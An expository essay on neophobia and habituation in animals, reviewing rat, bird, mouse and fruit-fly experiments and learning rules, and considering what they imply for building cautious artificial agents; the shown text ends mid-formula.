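# Animal caution towards novelty as a design precedent for cautious artificial agents

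## What caution towards the new is, and what copying it would involve

Neophobia is the avoidance of something, or a delay in approaching it, because it is new. Biologists have recorded it in insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. An animal that meets an unfamiliar object seldom just flees. It tends to stop, inspect the object from a distance and go closer in stages. Some artificial intelligence researchers have tried to give machines similar caution, so that a system in an unfamiliar situation would hold back from actions that could turn out to be mistakes. How far that can work depends on what the animal's caution consists of, and biologists still disagree about how to define and measure it.

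A common laboratory procedure brings out much of this behaviour within five minutes. In the version in *Home-cage behavior is impacted by stress exposure in rats*, experimenters keep a rat without food for 24 hours, then place it in the corner of a square arena with a single food pellet at the centre, on a circle of white paper. They time how long the rat takes to start chewing; sniffing the pellet or playing with it does not count. Hunger draws the rat to the middle, but rats in strange arenas tend to keep to the walls and start eating late. They often pause in what researchers call the stretched attend posture, standing still or nearly still and extending the head and forebody towards the unfamiliar thing while keeping most of the body out of reach.

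### What counts as new

A stimulus, place or combination of events is novel to an animal that has not met it before. The novelty may be a new object, food or place, or a familiar thing in a setting where the animal has never found it. Animals do not treat these kinds of novelty alike. Wallace and Barnett (1990), in *Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat*, housed wild-caught black rats in cross-shaped mazes, with food in one arm, water in another and the remaining two reserved for small metal or glass objects. Sixteen rats first had about a week to get used to an object in each of those two arms. The experimenters then put a different kind of object in one arm every day for twelve days, and the rats went in as promptly as before. Another eight rats spent the first week with both arms empty. When objects appeared there on the eighth day, most of these rats took longer to enter, and in some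 the delay persisted for all twelve days.

Both experiments used the same objects, so the objects' unfamiliarity cannot by itself explain the difference. Wallace and Barnett leave two explanations open. Rats may avoid an object only when the change is large enough, and swapping one small object for another may be too small a change. Or they may respond to something appearing where there was nothing before. In earlier experiments that Wallace and Barnett cite, black rats avoided a new object only in a region they already knew. The same object did not delay their exploration of a newly opened region, which fits the idea that the setting matters. The laboratory rat with its pellet is therefore mostly showing caution about a place, which may differ from the caution a wild rat shows when a block of wood appears on its usual path.

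Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, go further and argue that no stimulus is ever wholly new to the animal that perceives it. They note that a person who hesitated in front of a three-headed dragon, which nobody has ever met, would be reacting to more than its novelty. On their account, the brain compares each stimulus with past experience and innate fears, and stimuli differ in how closely they resemble these. They also doubt an earlier classification into five neophobias (of food, predators, social partners, objects and places) because the types overlap. For example, a raven might take a scarecrow for an object or for a predator, and an observer cannot tell which. The argument is conceptual, and no experiment settles it. But if novelty is distance from what an animal remembers, anyone who builds a novelty detector has to decide which differences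 count. The black rats evidently gave little weight to differences of shape that a person would notice at once.

### Avoidance, attraction and risk assessment

In its strict sense, the word neophobia refers to an animal's behaviour, whatever the animal feels. Dorfman and colleagues call it a fear, but they define fear as an internal state that generates actions to reduce the effect of something aversive, a definition broad enough to cover reluctance to eat bitter food.

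There is some evidence that neophilia, or attraction to the new, is a separate trait from neophobia rather than the other end of the same scale. *Energy Reserves, Information Need and a Pinch of Personality Determine Decision-Making* describes a different test for each in wild blue tits. To measure neophilia, the experimenters put a small coloured pyramid on an upper perch, where a bird had no reason to go except interest, and timed how long the bird took to touch it. To measure neophobia, they placed a cotton mop beside the feeder and timed the bird's return to its food. A bird can be slow in both tests or quick in both.

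Risk assessment is behaviour that gathers information about a possible danger, and the stretched attend posture is its best-studied form in rodents. *An 8-cage imaging system for automated analyses of mouse behavior* describes software that counted a stretch whenever a mouse moved slower than one centimetre a second and the ellipse fitted to its body was more than 2.3 times as long as it was wide. Eight mice in a new cage held the posture for 19% of the first hour and 6% of the second.

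Stretching and avoidance do not always go together, so a single score for "caution" can hide differences between them. *Altered explorative strategies and reactive coping style in the FSL rat model* compares ordinary laboratory rats with a strain used as a model of depression. Rats of that strain stretched more, which suggests greater caution. But they reached the exposed centre of the arena sooner, and moved more slowly once there.

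### The standard tests

Four procedures supply most of the laboratory evidence. In the open field test, which dates from the 1930s, experimenters put a rodent in a large, empty enclosure for at least five minutes and compare the time it spends along the walls with the time it spends in the centre. The elevated plus maze is a cross-shaped platform about 50 centimetres above the floor, with walls around two of its arms and none around the other two. Experimenters usually measure how much the animal goes onto the open arms. In novelty-suppressed feeding, they measure how long a hungry rat takes to start eating a food pellet in an unfamiliar enclosure. In the novel object test, common in work on birds, they put an unfamiliar object in or beside a food dish and measure how much longer the animal takes to eat.

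The first three are accepted as anxiety tests largely because medicines that reduce anxiety in people make rodents spend more time in the open or eat sooner. In *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, Gencturk and Unal (2024) report that this evidence is limited for the open field test. Benzodiazepines and one class of drugs that act on serotonin receptors change the animals' behaviour in that test, but several effective treatments for panic attacks and post-traumatic stress do not. They also report a continuing dispute over whether the tests measure fear of a present threat or anxiety about a possible one, two states that many researchers now think serve different functions.

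Posture also complicates scoring in the plus maze. A mouse with more than half its body on an open arm is scored as relaxed, but it may be stretching out to inspect that arm without intending to leave the walled one.

Housing also changes the results. Laboratory mice develop a lasting fear response to the plus maze after a single exposure. Zipple, Loflin and Kuo (2025), in *Transfer to a naturalistic setting restructures fear responses in laboratory mice*, moved adult mice into a large field enclosure and found that the response did not develop, and that mice that already had it returned to baseline behaviour. At least some of the fear measured in the maze therefore results from living in a small cage.

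### Why a delay does not show fear

Suppose a rat takes four minutes to reach the pellet. It may be afraid. It may also be less hungry than its neighbour, or more interested in the corners than in the food. Experimenters deal with hunger by measuring it: in *Modulation of AMPA receptor surface diffusion restores hippocampal plasticity and memory*, they returned each mouse to its home cage straight after the test and weighed what it ate in the next five minutes. For the novel object test, the remedy is a control trial with the same dish and no object, so that the quantity of interest becomes a difference:

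neophobia score = delay with the novel object − delay without it

Subtracting the time an animal takes to approach familiar food from the time it takes when something new is present can change a study's conclusion. In a seasonal comparison of captive house sparrows, birds caught in October went to their ordinary food dish faster than birds caught at other times of year because they wanted food more. The researchers found little sign that the birds' response to novelty had changed with the season. Kimball and Lattin (2023), in *The "Seven Deadly Sins" of Neophobia Experimental Design*, list unequal motivation and missing controls among seven faults that they find in many neophobia studies.

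Even a well-controlled measure of delay may not reveal a general disposition. Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, tested 26 wild-caught house sparrows after an overnight fast. On some days each bird found an odd object on its dish, such as a jingle bell or a drink umbrella; on others it had to enter an unfamiliar cage to reach familiar food. Both slowed feeding. Within the object trials, delay in approaching and delay in eating had a correlation of 0.95. Between the object and cage trials, no correlation was larger than 0.35 in either direction and none was statistically significant. A sample of 26 can reliably detect only fairly strong correlations, so a weak link remains possible, but a sparrow's reaction to a bell on its dish is a poor guide to how it will react to an unfamiliar cage.

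Inferring from an animal's delay that it feels fear is an even bigger step. The psychologist Tobias Grossmann proposed that humans are by nature more fearful than other apes, based partly on a comparison of how infants and apes responded to novel objects. In *Conceptualization, context, and comparison are key to understanding the evolution of fear*, Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2023) replied that current research does not support inferring an emotional state from that response alone. They call for several independent measures that agree, with proper controls.

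### Two research traditions with one word

Much of the confusion arises because two fields use the same terms but rarely the same methods. In *Neophobia is not only avoidance*, Greggor, Thornton and Clayton observe that psychologists focus on the mental mechanism and neglect whether the test resembles anything in the animal's life, while behavioural ecologists ask what the behaviour is good for and ignore how the animal assesses the stimulus. The fields also use "neophobia" differently. *Hippocampal Acetylcholine Depletion Has No Effect on Anxiety* uses "food neophobia" as another name for an anxiety test in which rats met unfamiliar food, apparatus and rooms all at once. In their review of the ecological work, Crane and Ferrari write about "predator neophobia", which researchers assess in new areas that might hold unknown predators, or with new objects and smells.

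Henry, Wilson and Lattin, in *Neural substrates and neuroendocrine mechanisms underlying neophobia in vertebrates*, set out to sort these "neophobias" by the brain mechanisms behind them. In both mammals and birds, the hippocampus (a structure central to memory) and the amygdala or its avian counterpart help evaluate novelty and decide how to respond. In mammals, caution about tastes, foods and smells also involves the insular and gustatory cortices. Serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline and the stress hormones all affect neophobia, but their effects depend on the context, the species and the animal's stage of life. Most of the evidence comes from mammals, especially laboratory-bred rodents, while ecologists have done much of their work on wild birds and fish. Some mechanisms are shared across species, but nobody has found a single neophobia circuit that an engineer could copy.

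### The vocabulary of artificial agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of what it does. The program is the agent. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward, according to a rule that the designer has written. Its policy is the mapping from observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that more reward accumulates. Later rewards usually count for less. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, training aims to maximise the expected sum

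r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the value V(s) of a situation s is the sum the agent can expect from there onwards.

Prediction error is the difference between what was expected and what occurred. For reward, the usual form is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the situation that follows s. Take an agent that has put the value of a corner at 5. It steps out, receives no reward, and arrives somewhere it values at 10. With γ at 0.9, δ is 0 + 9 − 5 = 4, and the learning rule raises the estimate for the corner.

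Some agents also have a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the agent's actions. The black rats held back when an object appeared in an arm of the maze that had always been empty. For an agent in that situation, the error in predicting reward may be zero, because nothing good or bad has happened, but the world model's error is large.

Nothing in this scheme makes an agent careful. The designer's starting values determine how the agent rates an action it has never tried. Many designers set those values high, or add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, because an agent that never explores learns little. The resulting behaviour is closer to neophilia, an attraction to novelty, than to caution. Caution has to come from an added mechanism, and animals are one place to look for one.

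### Animal caution as a design precedent

A design precedent is evidence that a mechanism works for some purpose under some conditions, not proof that anyone should copy it. Prolonged avoidance of a strange object in a familiar place, for example, seems to occur only in rat species that live alongside people, and Wallace and Barnett suggest that natural selection produced it where people kill rats vigorously. The precedent therefore comes from animals that live among people who devise traps for them. A program that reads web pages written by strangers may face a similar threat, but one that practises in a sealed simulator does not, and the same caution might only hinder it. Henry and colleagues note that neophobia can also hinder animals by keeping them from using new resources.

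To judge what a piece of animal evidence supports, we need to know what triggers the caution and what form it takes. An unfamiliar shape, a broken expectation and a conflict between hunger and danger are different triggers, and a machine would need a separate detector for each. A rat that waits by the wall stays safe but learns little, while one that stretches towards an unfamiliar object learns more at a small risk. A designer who copied only the waiting would get an agent that stalls.

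The caution also varies in how long it lasts. The mice in the new cage stretched much less in the second hour than in the first, while some of the black rats still hesitated after twelve days with objects that had never harmed them. An agent needs some rule for when to stop hesitating, and a bad rule could make it useless or reckless.

A rat protects itself by being cautious towards new things. The designer of an artificial agent usually wants the agent's caution to protect other things, such as the people nearby or the files on somebody's computer, and may not want the agent to protect itself at all.

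## Rats drawn to food and held back by danger (from 1944)

The American psychologist Neal Miller was testing a Freudian idea in rats when he noticed a pattern that interested him more. According to the biographical entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, he trained hungry rats to go down a short alley for food and then gave them an electric shock at the far end. On later trials the rats stopped partway, and they stopped further from the food if the shock had been stronger. Miller published his analysis in 1944. Psychologists call this an approach-avoidance conflict because the same place both attracts and repels the animal.

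### Two gradients and the point where they cross

Miller explained the stopping by two tendencies, to approach the food and to avoid the shock, both of which grow stronger as the rat nears the goal. McNaughton (2011), in *Fear, anxiety and their disorders*, recounts that in a range of experiments avoidance fell off faster with distance than approach did. The pull of the food is therefore stronger than the fear of the shock when the rat is far from the food, but weaker when it is close.

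Some invented numbers show how this works. Let d be the rat's distance from the food, and suppose that

approach = 10 − 0.5d

avoidance = 14 − 1.5d

Suppose a rat's tendency to approach the food is 10 − 0.5d and its tendency to avoid it is 14 − 1.5d, where d is its distance from the food. At a distance of 6, approach is 7 and avoidance is 5, so the rat moves forward. At a distance of 2, approach is 9 and avoidance is 11, so it backs away. The two tendencies are equal at a distance of 4, where both are 8. A rat that strays from this point in either direction tends to return to it, and Miller's rats did waver around it. An artificial agent that chose each step by comparing two such numbers would stall there too.

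The dithering depends on avoidance having a steeper slope than approach. If approach were steeper, a rat that got past the point where the two slopes cross would run all the way to the food, and a rat that fell short of it would retreat.

The model also accounts for the effect of a stronger shock. If the avoidance intercept rises from 14 to 16, the crossing moves out to d = 6. A drug that lowers the intercept to 12 brings the crossing in to d = 2. Extra hunger can do the same. If approach becomes 12 − 0.5d and avoidance keeps its original intercept of 14, the lines again cross at d = 2. An experimenter who recorded only where the rats stopped could not tell a calmer rat from a hungrier one. The conflict is stronger in the hungry rat, where both tendencies stand at 11, than in the drugged rat, where both stand at 9. Both figures are higher than the original 8, so a drug that lets a rat get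 closer without reaching the food can leave it in a stronger conflict than before.

Drawing the gradients as straight lines is a simplification. In *Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, experimenters trained 16 rats to run along a 20-foot runway for sugar water and measured their speed over successive stretches. The approach gradient had a curved component as well as a straight one. The argument about the crossing still holds, because it only requires the avoidance gradient to be steeper than the approach gradient where the two meet.

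### Grooming in the middle of a conflict

Miller gave the rats sodium amylobarbitone, a barbiturate that doctors then commonly prescribed for anxiety. The drug changed where the conflict arose and what the rats did there. It shifted the balance between approach and avoidance without abolishing either. McNaughton takes this as early evidence of a separate brain system for conflict. The result does not require one, since a drug that only weakened avoidance somewhat would move the place where the conflict arose in the same way.

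The stronger hint came from Robert Hinde, an ethologist (a biologist who studies natural behaviour), who discussed Miller's work in a 1966 textbook. Hinde pointed out that a rat in the alley may run a little way, hesitate, turn back and oscillate around a point short of the goal. It may also stop there and groom itself. Evenly matched tendencies to approach and avoid the goal can explain the oscillation, but not the grooming. McNaughton infers that conflict also activates a further process with its own behaviour. Jeffrey Gray, whose early ideas Miller had helped to shape, later built a theory of anxiety on that possibility.

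### New objects on old paths

Miller's rats had felt the shock, but wild rats also hold back from things that have never hurt them. Ecologists at Oxford found this during the Second World War while working out how to protect food stocks. The zoologist Anthony Barnett described the behaviour in *The Wild Rat* (Natural History, 1959). Wild rats in a settled colony use the same paths every night between their nests and their food. If someone puts a harmless object on one of these paths, the rats may abandon that part of their range for hours or days. The Oxford group called this the new object reaction, and Barnett renamed it neophobia in 1958.

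Barnett reported that laboratory rats do not react this way. Wild rats react this way only in places they know. When released into a strange area, they usually explore it, even though the release has just disturbed them. If they find a hiding place, they soon come out again to sniff about.

The avoidance occurs mainly at first contact. Once Wallace and Barnett's black rats had entered a maze arm containing a new object, they visited the arm about as often as before and stayed about as long. Wallace and Barnett also cite earlier work in which removing an object had no effect on brown rats, while moving a familiar object could lead to avoidance.

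If rats are wary of a new object because it disturbs familiar surroundings, rats whose surroundings change all the time should be less wary. Boice trapped wild rats on a landfill where the refuse was constantly being rearranged. He caught them after 15 minutes on average, including high-ranking rats, which usually avoid traps in more stable places. This fits the idea, although landfill rats may differ from other rats in more than this. An experiment on laboratory rats gives the idea less support. Modlinska, Chrzanowska and Pisula (2020), in *Variability of enriched environment does not enhance the enrichment effect*, found that more stimulating housing made rats less wary of new food, but rearranging the contents every day did not reduce their wariness further. Laboratory rats may have too little caution to begin with for this result to be conclusive.

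### Food sampling and bait shyness

Food neophobia is reluctance to eat unfamiliar food. A wild rat eventually approaches a new food, but at first it eats very little. If the food tastes acceptable and does no harm, the rat eats more. If the food is poisoned, the rat may fall ill before eating any more, and it often survives because it ate so little. It then associates that food with illness and refuses it, which is known as bait shyness or poison shyness.

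Barnett explains that putting down the same poison again makes matters worse because it strengthens what the rats have learned. A deadlier poison does not solve the problem either. Some rat populations became shy of baits containing sodium fluoroacetate, which is several times more toxic than strychnine. The Oxford ecologists instead used prebaiting, in which they laid harmless bait for several days, until the rats ate it readily, and then added the poison. Sampling protects a rat against food that is dangerous from the start, but not against food that someone poisons after the rat has come to accept it.

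Caution can delay rats' acceptance of even a food they turn out to like. In *Experiments on the food preferences of wild rats*, Barnett and Spencer ran 76 feeding experiments, each lasting 6 to 35 days, on colonies of wild brown rats kept in closed rooms. Nearly all the experiments offered a choice of two foods, with plenty of both. In the first two tests of wholemeal against whole wheat, the rats had never met wholemeal. Barnett and Spencer report that the rats took several days to show a preference for it.

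Wild rats showed milder caution in the field study *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*. They mostly left a pellet with a new flavour until last, but the gap before they took it was no longer than the gaps between ordinary pellets. When the researchers put new food in one part of a box and familiar food in another, the rats gathered information about the new food as well as avoiding it. They investigated it much more often than the familiar food and tended to leave without taking any, especially on the first day.

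Some apparent caution about food may be caution about its location. In *Diet sampling by wild Norway rats offered several unfamiliar foods*, rats of wild stock had one food cup in its usual place and three in new places. The three cups contained unfamiliar foods for some rats and the usual food for others. Both groups took equally long to first visit the new cups. Wallace and Barnett also distinguish the two reactions, since a rat that eats less than expected of a new mixture has already come into contact with it.

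Rats can also avoid a poisoned food without ever having been ill. *Social factors in the poison avoidance and feeding behavior* covers ten experiments with wild and domesticated rats. When the adults of a wild colony had learned to avoid one of two palatable diets, their pups ate none of that diet, and they kept avoiding it after the experimenters moved them to an enclosure away from the adults. The researchers suggest that the pups first follow the adults to the safe food. Ordinary neophobia may then help keep them away from the other diet, which is still unfamiliar to them.

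### Montgomery's two drives

In 1955 the psychologist K. C. Montgomery proposed that anything new arouses both fear and a drive to explore, so a rat can be in conflict without ever having been shocked or fed. He based this partly on the finding that rats explored raised, open alleys less readily than enclosed ones. This work later led to the elevated plus maze.

Montgomery's account fits what naturalists had seen. The ecologist John Calhoun observed that wild rats repeatedly approach a new object and flee from it, making gradually closer contact as they get used to it. But a theory with two opposed drives, curiosity and fear, can explain almost anything after the event, because we can attribute whatever the rat does to the drive that was stronger. The theory is testable only if we can use it to predict which drive will be stronger.

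Sheldon (1969), in *Preference for Familiar Versus Novel Stimuli*, tested one candidate, the total amount of novelty around the animal. She put an ornament or a locket in the home cages of 36 laboratory rats for two weeks. Each rat then had one trial a day on an unfamiliar Y-shaped runway, where it could enter a box containing the familiar object or one containing a new object. She repeated the experiment with another 36 rats. Judging from her statistics, 52 of the 72 rats chose the familiar object on the first day. By the twelfth day, 48 of the 72 chose the new one, although each rat had spent only about eight minutes on the runway in total.

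Before the last trial, Sheldon put half the rats for an hour in a cage with strange objects and smells, a hamster and six unfamiliar rats. This half tended to go back to choosing the familiar object. She also ran eight single-trial tests with other settings, objects, smells and animals. In all eight, most rats preferred the familiar option, and the preference was statistically significant in six.

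Sheldon concluded that rats seek out novelty when there is little of it and withdraw when there is too much. Montgomery's theory can explain this if strange surroundings increase fear. In both explanations, a rat's response to a new object depends heavily on how much else is new. But Sheldon placed her rats on the runway, so they could not stay at home, and the box with the familiar object may have been the closest thing they had to a refuge.

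### Free and forced exploration

The same problem affects the open field test. As *The open field test. A critical review* points out, the animal has just been moved from its home surroundings, and a wall prevents it from escaping. This exploration is forced, and a rat that runs about may be looking for a way out. In free exploration, the rat starts somewhere it knows and can stay there. It should be slow to leave if novelty itself repels rats, but should go out readily if the trouble comes from being forced into the new place.

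Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula (2012), in *Response to spatial and nonspatial change in wild (WWCPS) and Wistar rats*, let 32 rats choose whether to leave a small container and enter a maze. Sixteen were ordinary laboratory rats. The other sixteen came from a wild-derived strain but were born in the laboratory, so their caution could not come from their own experience of traps or predators. Each day the experimenters carried each rat to the maze in the container, waited a minute, opened a trapdoor and let it move freely for six minutes. The laboratory rats came out after 2 to 6 seconds on average, and the wild-derived rats after 20 to 50.

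Laboratory rats hardly seem to avoid a mild novelty that they are free to approach or ignore. Later work by Pisula, Modlińska and their colleagues supports this. When the researchers rearranged or added tunnels in a chamber that laboratory rats already knew and could enter freely, the rats generally responded by exploring, especially when the change made the chamber more complex. Much of the fear that laboratory rats show in the open field may therefore come from handling, exposure and confinement.

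The wild-derived rats' behavior is harder to interpret. They hesitated even though nobody forced them out, which suggests that force does not fully explain the hesitation. But their delay did not reliably shorten over 15 daily sessions, and by then the maze was hardly new. They may have been wary of leaving cover. Stryjek and colleagues note that a wild rat leaving its burrow almost always puts its head out first, freezes, and listens and sniffs for a while. The rats may also have been reacting to being carried by people, whom wild rats fear even after long handling.

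Most of Wallace and Barnett's black rats hesitated in a maze where they lived, even though nothing forced them into the arms with the objects. This is clearer evidence that novelty itself can repel rats. The two-drive account therefore fits wild rats in familiar places better than it fits laboratory rats offered a mild change.

The wild-derived rats remained attentive despite their caution. After ten sessions, the Warsaw researchers moved or replaced an object in one part of the maze. The laboratory rats divided their time about evenly between the changed part and a comparable unchanged one. The wild-derived rats were slow to come out, but they spent more time in the changed part than in the unchanged one.

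## How caution wears off with safe exposure (from 1959)

Prebaiting works because a rat that eats a new food for several days without harm stops being careful with it. Psychologists distinguish two effects of harmless exposure. In habituation, an animal responds less to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. In latent inhibition, an animal learns more slowly about a stimulus that it met earlier without consequence. A rat that has habituated to a sound no longer stops when it hears it. If the sound later starts to precede a shock, latent inhibition makes the rat slow to learn that the sound predicts the shock.

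### Habituation and the stored model

When an unfamiliar sound or light appears, an animal usually stops what it is doing and turns towards it. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) summarises the explanation that the Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov proposed for why this orienting response fades. In his account, the brain stores a model of past stimulation and compares each new input with it. A mismatch triggers the response, and the closer the match, the more the brain suppresses the response. This implies that a familiar sound played more quietly should draw attention again, because it no longer matches the model.

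Philip Groves and Richard Thompson based a different explanation on recordings from the spinal cords of cats. Some neurons responded less with each repetition of a stimulus. Others responded more strongly at first, which is called sensitisation, and their responses declined only later. Groves and Thompson proposed that an animal's behaviour reflects the sum of both effects. Their account does not require a stored model of the stimulus, so a fading response does not by itself show that an animal remembers what it met.

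Thompson and William Spencer listed the main features of habituation in 1966. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) reviewed that list, changed few of the features substantially and added one about long-term habituation. Its definition of habituation excludes any decline in response caused by tired muscles or by sense organs that have lost sensitivity.

Habituation differs from fatigue partly because it is specific to the stimulus, although it spreads to similar ones. In *Horse Behavior, Physiology and Emotions during Habituation to a Treadmill*, horses became less flighty with repeated exposure to obstacles. When the researchers replaced the obstacles with a treadmill, flightiness returned to its starting level, and the horses flared their nostrils more than at the start. The treadmill may have been more alarming than the obstacles, but exhausted horses could not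 have reacted so strongly to it.

A strong, unrelated stimulus can also bring the old response back, which is called dishabituation.

Stahlman (2011) demonstrated this in crabs that had stopped withdrawing from a visual imitation of a predator. A 10-second noise at 89 decibels made no significant difference. After a 50-second noise at 95 decibels, the crabs withdrew from the imitation again. The second noise was both longer and louder, so it is unclear which change mattered, but neither would have relieved muscle fatigue.

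The response also returns, at least partly, if the stimulus is withheld for a while. This spontaneous recovery is weaker evidence against fatigue, because tired muscles also recover with rest. Over repeated rounds of habituation and recovery, however, the response declines faster each time, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that the animal has retained something from earlier rounds. Weak stimuli also produce faster habituation than strong ones, but if fatigue were the cause, strong stimuli should produce the faster decline.

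According to *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, short gaps between stimuli produce faster but less durable habituation than longer gaps do.

### Latent inhibition and the Pearce-Hall rule

In 1959 Robert Lubow and Ulric Moore reported that they had repeatedly shown sheep and goats a stimulus that led to nothing, then trained them to lift a leg in response to a signal. The animals needed more training trials when the signal was the familiar stimulus than when it was a new one. Lubow and Moore called this effect latent inhibition.

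The result is awkward for any theory in which animals learn only from errors in predicting outcomes. The best-known theory of this kind, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, has roughly this form:

change in V = k(λ − V)

Here V is how strongly the cue predicts the shock, λ is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it does not, and k is a learning rate. During harmless exposure V and λ are both 0, so V does not change. When the first shock comes, the error is 1 whether the cue is familiar or new, so the animal should learn equally fast about both. Rescorla and Wagner suggested that exposure might make a cue less noticeable, but their theory did not explain how.

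John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall supplied one in 1980 by making attention to a cue depend on recent prediction error. In a simplified form, with A for attention and g for the rate at which it updates, their rule is:

next A = g|λ − V| + (1 − g)A

change in V = kAλ

Suppose that attention starts at 1, g is 0.5 and nothing follows the cue. Attention halves with each exposure, so after five exposures it is about 0.03. If a shock then follows the cue and k is 0.2, V rises to only 0.006, compared with 0.2 for a new cue. But the shock was a large error, so attention jumps back to about 0.52. After a second shock, V is 0.11 for the familiar cue and 0.4 for the new one, so the familiar cue is still behind, but the animal is learning about it much faster than it did at the first shock.

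In this theory, animals also pay less attention to a cue that always precedes a shock once they predict the shock accurately. They still fear the cue but have little left to learn about it, so low attention does not mean that they consider the cue safe.

### Changing dopamine during safe exposure

Kutlu, Zachry and Melugin (2022) measured and then altered mice's brain responses during harmless exposure. They recorded dopamine, a chemical messenger best known for its role in reward learning, in the core of the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain. A burst of white noise that signalled nothing produced a dopamine response when the mice first heard it. The response shrank over the six or seven bursts of the first session and was smaller still the next day.

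In the main experiment, mice heard a tone or saw a light 33 times in each of four sessions. The researchers then gave them a foot shock after this cue and after a new one. On the first trial, before any shock, the mice froze no more to one cue than to the other. By the end of that session they froze more to the new cue, but by the end of the next session the difference had disappeared. The earlier harmless exposure had slowed their learning about the familiar cue but hadn't prevented it.

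The researchers then used light to stimulate or silence the dopamine fibres in other mice whenever the cue appeared during the harmless sessions. The six stimulated mice later learned about the familiar cue as readily as about the new one. The four mice with silenced fibres showed stronger latent inhibition than the 11 controls, and it persisted into the second session of shocks. Four mice is a small group, but the two treatments had opposite effects on later learning, which is good evidence that the dopamine response influences it.

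Some theorists hold that an animal connects the harmless cue with its surroundings, and that this connection later interferes with new learning. If dopamine helped to form the connection, silencing dopamine should have weakened latent inhibition, but latent inhibition grew stronger. Kutlu and colleagues therefore favour an explanation based on novelty and attention, though they accept that their results do not rule out every account that relies on learned connections. The Pearce-Hall rule, for example, also fits the results because it ties attention to what the animal has learned to expect.

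### Lost attention, learned safety or interference

Kutlu and colleagues presented the familiar cue to eight mice together with a cue they already feared. If the mice had learned that the familiar cue meant safety, it should have calmed them, but it did not reduce their freezing. A new cue did, probably by distracting them. These results count against the idea that the familiar cue had become an active safety signal.

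An animal could still learn that a cue leads to nothing without treating it as protection. *Adolescent male and female rats show enhanced latent inhibition of conditioned fear* interprets latent inhibition this way. Harmless exposure to the cue delayed fear learning in both adolescent and adult rats, and the effect lasted longer in the adolescents. But learning would also be slower if the rats had stopped paying attention to the cue, so we can't tell from the delay which explanation is right.

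Hall and Gabriel Rodríguez propose that an animal initially expects any new event to have some consequence. Harmless exposure then both lowers the animal's attention to the event and teaches it that nothing follows. *Inhibitory Properties of a Latent Inhibitor After Preexposure* describes a result that only this combined account predicts. The account would make latent inhibition similar to neophobia, because both would begin with an expectation about new things. Kutlu's mice showed no sign of such an expectation before the first shock, but freezing may be too extreme a response to reveal a mild expectation.

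Alternatively, the animal may learn about the danger normally but have trouble using what it has learned, because the memory of harmless exposure competes with the memory of the shock. *Impaired Latent Inhibition in GDNF-Deficient Mice Exposed to Chronic Stress* describes a related theory by Ina Weiner and Joram Feldon, in which the core of the nucleus accumbens controls the switch from the old association to the new one. If the memories compete, a change of circumstances might reveal the fear without another shock, which would not happen if the animal had paid too little attention to learn about the danger.

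Stimulating the dopamine fibres during only the first pairing of cue and shock was enough to abolish latent inhibition in Kutlu's mice. This suggests that latent inhibition comes from a shortage of attention at the moment of learning, but the same brain region also has a role at that moment in the switching theory, which could therefore explain the result too. The distinction would also matter in a machine, because an agent that never recorded a warning needs a different repair from one that recorded it but still acts on an older record of safety.

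### Why a new place can restore caution

Kutlu and colleagues gave seven more mice the harmless exposures in one enclosure and the shocks in another. Latent inhibition disappeared, and the dopamine response to the familiar cue was no longer smaller than the response to the new one.

Wagner had proposed in the 1970s that such effects arise because an animal that repeatedly meets a stimulus in one place links the two in memory. When the animal returns, the place activates the memory of the stimulus in advance, and the stimulus then produces a weaker response. A different place does not activate the memory, so the response recovers. The theory also predicts that spending time in the original place without the stimulus should weaken the link and restore the response. Dissegna and colleagues report that this happens in crabs and in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only a few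 hundred neurons.

But the novelty of a strange place may make an animal more responsive to everything. To separate the two explanations, experimenters let animals get used to the second place before testing them there. Hall and Channell did this with rats that had stopped orienting to a flashing light. The rats oriented to it again in an unfamiliar place, but not in one they had had time to explore. Rats' caution about a new flavour followed the same pattern. Crabs, worms and chicks, however, responded to the old stimulus again even when the second place was familiar.

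Four-day-old chicks ran in a wheel until a loud sound made them stop. Once they had habituated to the sound, the researchers changed some features of the surroundings, varying how many. The more features stayed the same, the more habituation the chicks kept. In crabs, the effect of changing the setting depended on the timing of training. Crabs that had seen a moving shape at intervals of 171 seconds tried to escape from it again in a changed setting, while crabs trained without intervals did not.

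How far learned calm carries over to other situations therefore depends on the species, the response and the schedule of exposure. A rat's calm in one cage may partly reflect how well it knows another.

### Reassurance from other animals

Losing caution through direct experience takes time and exposes the animal to the risk it is trying to assess. Company can shorten the process, an effect known as social release from neophobia. Forkman reported in 1991 that company increased gerbils' feeding on new food but not on familiar food.

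Such help may explain why many of the most innovative animals explore a great deal even though they are wary of new objects and foods. Some primatologists propose that these animals rely on experienced companions to show them which new things are worth exploring. They also suggest that captive animals are less neophobic partly because their keepers provide social information and partly because captivity has fewer dangers.

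An animal in company may approach a new thing sooner because it learns from the others that the thing is safe, because a group may spot predators earlier, or because others would otherwise take the food. Only the information about safety would be useful to an artificial agent that copied its neighbours, and only if the neighbours had tested the thing themselves. If a hundred agents relaxed because they saw one another relax, they would have no more evidence of safety than the first of them had.

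### Fruit flies at a doorway

Caution can decline gradually in an animal with a very small brain. In *Coping with space neophobia in Drosophila melanogaster* (2015), Cohen, Benjamini and Golani put each of 24 fruit-fly pupae beside a piece of apple in an arena 45 millimetres across. An open doorway about five times as wide as a fly led to an empty arena 130 millimetres across. They tracked each fly for 72 hours and did not handle it after it emerged.

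One fly walked about 11 metres over 29 hours before it first went through the doorway from the small arena into the large one. For nearly eight hours after that, it went back into the small arena every time it reached the doorway from the large side. Of the 24 flies, 22 became more likely to go through the doorway the more they visited it. All 24 covered relatively more distance in the large arena as time went on.

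For each fly, the researchers modelled the probability p of going through on visit number t as:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + βt

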